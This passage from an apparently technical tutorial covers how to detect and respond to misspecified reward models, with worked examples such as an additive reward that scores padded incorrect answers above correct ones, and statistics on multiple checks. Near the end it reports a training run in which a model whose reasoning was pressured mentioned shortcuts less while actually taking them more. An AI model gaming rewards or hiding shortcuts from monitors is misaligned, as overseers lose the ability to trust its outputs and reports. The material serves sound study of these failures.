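- An interval from −0.19 to 0.29. The result is not statistically significant, but the misfit could be nearly three times the limit, so the designer needs more data.

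### Does the decision change?

The designer can check whether a misfit matters by refitting the data with a looser structure and seeing whether the choice, ranking or release would change. Gelman and colleagues write that no general rule determines when a failed check requires a change, because that depends on the goals and costs of the analysis.

A survey in Bangladesh asked people with arsenic in their wells whether they would switch to a neighbour's well. One model predicted the answers better than another by 3.7 standard errors, mainly because of 10 to 15 people whose wells had very high arsenic levels but who did not want to switch. The researchers left the misfit alone because more elaborate models led to the same recommendations.

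Gelman and Shalizi give an example with the opposite outcome. They modelled how American voters' choices depend on income, at first assuming the same slope in every state. Graphs showed that this assumption was wrong. When they let the slope vary by state, they found a much larger voting gap between rich and poor people in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. Anyone studying politics and inequality would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the first model.

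The additive reward passes for one decision and fails for two others:

| Decision | Additive reward | With the interaction | Same choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct and complete answer, or an ordinary answer with a fault | 0.99 against 0.09 or less | 1 against 0 | Yes |
| A correct and complete answer, or an incorrect one padded to C = 3 | 0.99 against 1.89 | 1 against 0 | No |
| Release system X or system Y | 0.81 against 0.79 | 0.81 against 0.89 | No |

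System X is the original system. System Y's answers are correct 89% of the time and complete 89% of the time, and its two faults always occur together, so 89% of its answers are good. Among ordinary answers, the additive reward always ranks the good ones first. But an average also depends on the size of each score, and the score of −0.81 for an answer with both faults pulls System Y's average below System X's. A designer could safely use this reward to pick the best of several ordinary answers, but not to choose between systems or to train one.

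The test's reliability depends on the cases and the looser structure it uses. A designer who plans to train on the reward has to include cases with the kinds of answers that training could produce. A decision that stays the same under one looser structure could still change under another.

### Small errors in the model of a person

A misfit that looks negligible in the data can greatly change the reward a designer infers from behaviour. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study this for rewards fitted by maximum likelihood. They measure the error in the assumed model of the person by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real and assumed choices.

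Their first result is that, for any data set with continuous actions and any error above zero, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that error of the assumed model in every situation, but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The squared error in the reward's parameters is more than half its largest possible value.

In a simplified version of their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the reward is highest when the number equals an unknown parameter. The person behaves as the designer assumes, except that when the parameter is below 0.001, they give a billion times the usual weight to numbers in a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is narrow enough, this hardly changes their behaviour overall. But when they pick 0.9, the designer infers that the parameter is near 1, when it is actually near 0.

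Such a person is very contrived, because their behaviour departs from the model at exactly the action that the designer observed. Hong and colleagues also prove a positive result under a condition called strong log-concavity. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards, by at least a fixed amount c, as the reward's parameters change. Then

average squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person,

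where the second average covers the situations that the person actually meets. If c is 4 and the average error in the model is 0.02, the squared error averages at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.1. Halving the error in the model halves the bound.

Roughly, the condition means that if raising a parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action more attractive again. This is often plausible. For example, raising the reward for chocolate should never make someone switch to vanilla. But Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem where the condition fails.

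Hong and colleagues ran experiments with simulated people who underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, or cared too much about immediate rewards. They also used recordings of ten real people playing a spacecraft-landing game. In every case, the inferred reward improved as the model of the person became more accurate. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on the bound when its condition fails could lead to catastrophically bad inference without anyone noticing.

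Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They work out exactly how far behaviour can depart from an assumed model before the error in the inferred reward passes a given threshold, and conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. Part of the difference may arise because Hong and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the data determine a single reward, although behaviour is often compatible with many.

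Good predictions of people's choices are weak evidence that the inferred reward is right. A designer can refit the reward under several plausible models of the person and check whether the system would behave differently. For example, one model might assume the person is more shortsighted, and another might assume a stronger habit of picking the first answer.

### False alarms and false comfort from many checks

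Even if nothing is wrong with a structure, 20 independent checks with a 5% threshold have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each check to 0.25%, which reduces that chance to about 5%.

However, the correction makes real misfits harder to detect. A check that detects a given misfit 80% of the time at the 5% threshold detects it only 41% of the time at the stricter one. For a reward or a monitor, missing a dangerous misfit can be much worse than investigating a false alarm.

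If more data are available, the designer can run all 20 checks at the 5% threshold and repeat only the failed ones on fresh data. When nothing is wrong, the chance that any check fails twice is again about 5%. If a check has an 80% chance of detecting a misfit in each round, it has a 64% chance of detecting it in both, compared with 41% under the correction.

Even twenty passed checks could not have detected the problem with padding if they all used ordinary answers. A report should therefore list every check, including those that passed, with the cases it covered and the smallest misfit it would probably have detected. For example, a designer could write: "We found no interaction in 100 chosen answers. We would have detected an interaction of 0.34 or more at least 80% of the time. We did not test padded answers." Readers can also see from the full list whether a reported failure came from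 the only check or from one of twenty.

People also tend to look harder for errors when they dislike a result. Gelman and colleagues describe an election forecast that gave Joe Biden a 99% chance of winning the US popular vote in 2020. This seemed too high, so they checked the model, found bugs and lowered the figure to 98%. If the first figure had looked plausible, they might never have found the bugs. They still think a model that was revised along the way but has survived severe tests is often more trustworthy than one that was chosen in advance and never tested.

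### Choosing a response

The best response to a misfit that matters depends mainly on whether the designer knows what is missing and whether anyone will train a system on the result.

#### Add the missing part

This is usually the best option when the cause is known, because it corrects the fault and the designer can then test the new structure. In the question-answering example, the designer would add the interaction.

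Adding the interaction can introduce a new fault. The fitted reward is then A × C, so a correct answer padded to C = 2 scores 2, twice as much as a correct answer that is complete without padding. The designer can't tell from the original 1,000 answers whether padding deserves the higher score, because none of them has C = 2. If experts see no value in padding, the designer should also cap coverage at 1.

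*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) mentions that misfit in a model of a person can be reduced by adding detail by hand or by learning the model from data. Learning it from data is difficult without some prior knowledge of how people err, according to earlier work that Hong and colleagues cite.

Sometimes the fault is in the designer's beliefs about the environment rather than in the reward. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, call a reward misspecified if some behaviour that is optimal under it violates the designer's expectations. In their example, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, and the designer has confused the two. Any reward that looks right to the designer makes the agent press the wrong switch, so rewriting the reward cannot help. Their method uses the stated reward to work out what the designer might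 expect, then asks the designer about it.

#### Limit use to the range checked

The designer can keep using the additive reward to pick among ordinary answers and send any answer with C above 1 to a person. This takes little work and doesn't require knowing the right structure. It is less suitable for training, because a system can leave the checked range in ways that the recorded features don't show. For example, an answer can have C at 1 and still cite an invented source.

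#### Act cautiously under the doubt

If several structures fit the data, the designer can score each answer by the lowest value any of them gives it. For example, an incorrect answer padded to C = 3 gets 1.89 from the additive reward and 0 from the capped product, so its score is 0. Low-quantile scoring applies the same idea to hidden context.

Caution is possible without choosing between the structures, but it protects only against doubts that at least one of them represents. It can also penalise good but unusual answers. Where the structures disagree strongly, asking an expert to grade the answer avoids that penalty and shows which structure is closer to the truth.

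#### Use predictions that allow for misfit

An ordinary Bayesian posterior becomes more certain as data accumulate, even if the structure is wrong. It usually settles on the single best setting of the parameters, and its predictions can then be both confident and incorrect. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, propose an alternative. Both methods choose a distribution Q over the parameters θ, but they minimise different quantities:

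ordinary: −Σ ∫ log p(yᵢ | θ) dQ(θ) + KL(Q, prior)

prediction-oriented: −Σ log ∫ p(yᵢ | θ) dQ(θ) + KL(Q, prior).

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler distance. The ordinary method scores the predictions of each parameter setting separately and averages the scores, which favours one best setting. The prediction-oriented method averages the predictions first and then scores the result, so it can keep several settings if each explains some of the data.

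Suppose brevity raises grades by 0.3 on half of the questions and lowers them by 0.3 on the rest. The ordinary posterior concentrates near a weight of zero. The prediction-oriented posterior can keep weights near both 0.3 and −0.3, which shows that brevity matters but the direction of its effect depends on something else. McLatchie and colleagues prove that, with enough data, their method predicts better than ordinary posteriors whenever some mixture of settings beats the best single one. If the model is right, the two predict about equally well.

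*Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference between the two methods' predictions to check the model's structure. If the predictions differ more on the real data than on data simulated from the fitted model, the structure is probably wrong.

They also compared the two posteriors by eye on simulated seismic data, where 16 sensors measured travel times through the ground. The posteriors were almost identical when the sensor positions were correct, but clearly differed when the positions were wrong, and the ordinary one was then overconfident near the sensors. Computing both took about twice as long as computing one. Unlike most checks, this one gives the designer a replacement if the model fails. But it does not show which part of the model is wrong, and Liu and colleagues found misfit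 harder to detect in models with many parameters.

The method would not fix the additive reward. Averaging weighted sums gives another weighted sum, so the average score would still rise with padding. McLatchie and colleagues guarantee accurate uncertainty only if some mixture reproduces the real process, and no mixture of sums can reproduce a product. These posteriors are also harder to compute than ordinary ones because they have no explicit formula. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie and Sharrock, 2026) offers an approximation that has one.

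#### Replace the structure with an overall judgement

A judge who gives one overall score can notice a fault that no criterion mentions and need not let one quality make up for another. But in the medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, using an overall score recovered less than half of the appropriateness lost under the weighted sum.

An overall judgement also assumes that one scale can rank all answers, that the judge notices serious errors, and that the judge applies the same standard every time. These assumptions are harder to check than a written formula, and a bad score does not show which quality caused it. Separate marks for each quality are still worth collecting for diagnosis, even if they no longer determine the reward. The designer also needs assessments from someone other than the judge for comparison.

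### Patching until the check passes

A patch can pass a check without fixing anything. Suppose a check detects a misfit 80% of the time, and the designer tries five useless patches, testing each on new data. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Testing every patch on the same data is no better, because the designer can fit the patches to quirks of those cases.

It helps to write down why each patch should work before testing it, to count the patches, and to keep one set of cases for a single final test. If that test fails, the next patch needs a new set.

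Training on the check is worse, because the system then learns to pass it. For example, in a small training run in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, a model under direct pressure on its written reasoning mentioned shortcuts less often, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became more common. Adding known failures to the training data is reasonable, but the next check then needs kinds of failures that the system has not trained on.

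Even using a check only to choose between saved versions of a model makes its score for the chosen version less reliable. Suppose a team saves 50 equally good versions, and the panel that grades them has random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The version with the highest grade will appear about 2.2 points better than average, so the team should grade it again on new prompts.

### When to repeat the checks

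A check applies to the cases, the model and the people it covered. Different changes call for different checks:

| Change | What may have gone wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| More training | Answers have moved into a range that nobody checked | Blind expert grades of new answers from the trained model |
| A new model | It can raise the reward in ways the old one could not | The search for bad answers with high rewards, with the new model writing them |
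| A new kind of user | The same marks are worth more or less to these users | Blind grades from experts who know these users, for all four combinations of marks |

Between these checks, the designer can track how many answers fall outside the range already covered. If none of the original 1,000 answers had C above 1, but 3 of the latest 100 do, the increase is too large to be chance, and the designer should check the reward again.
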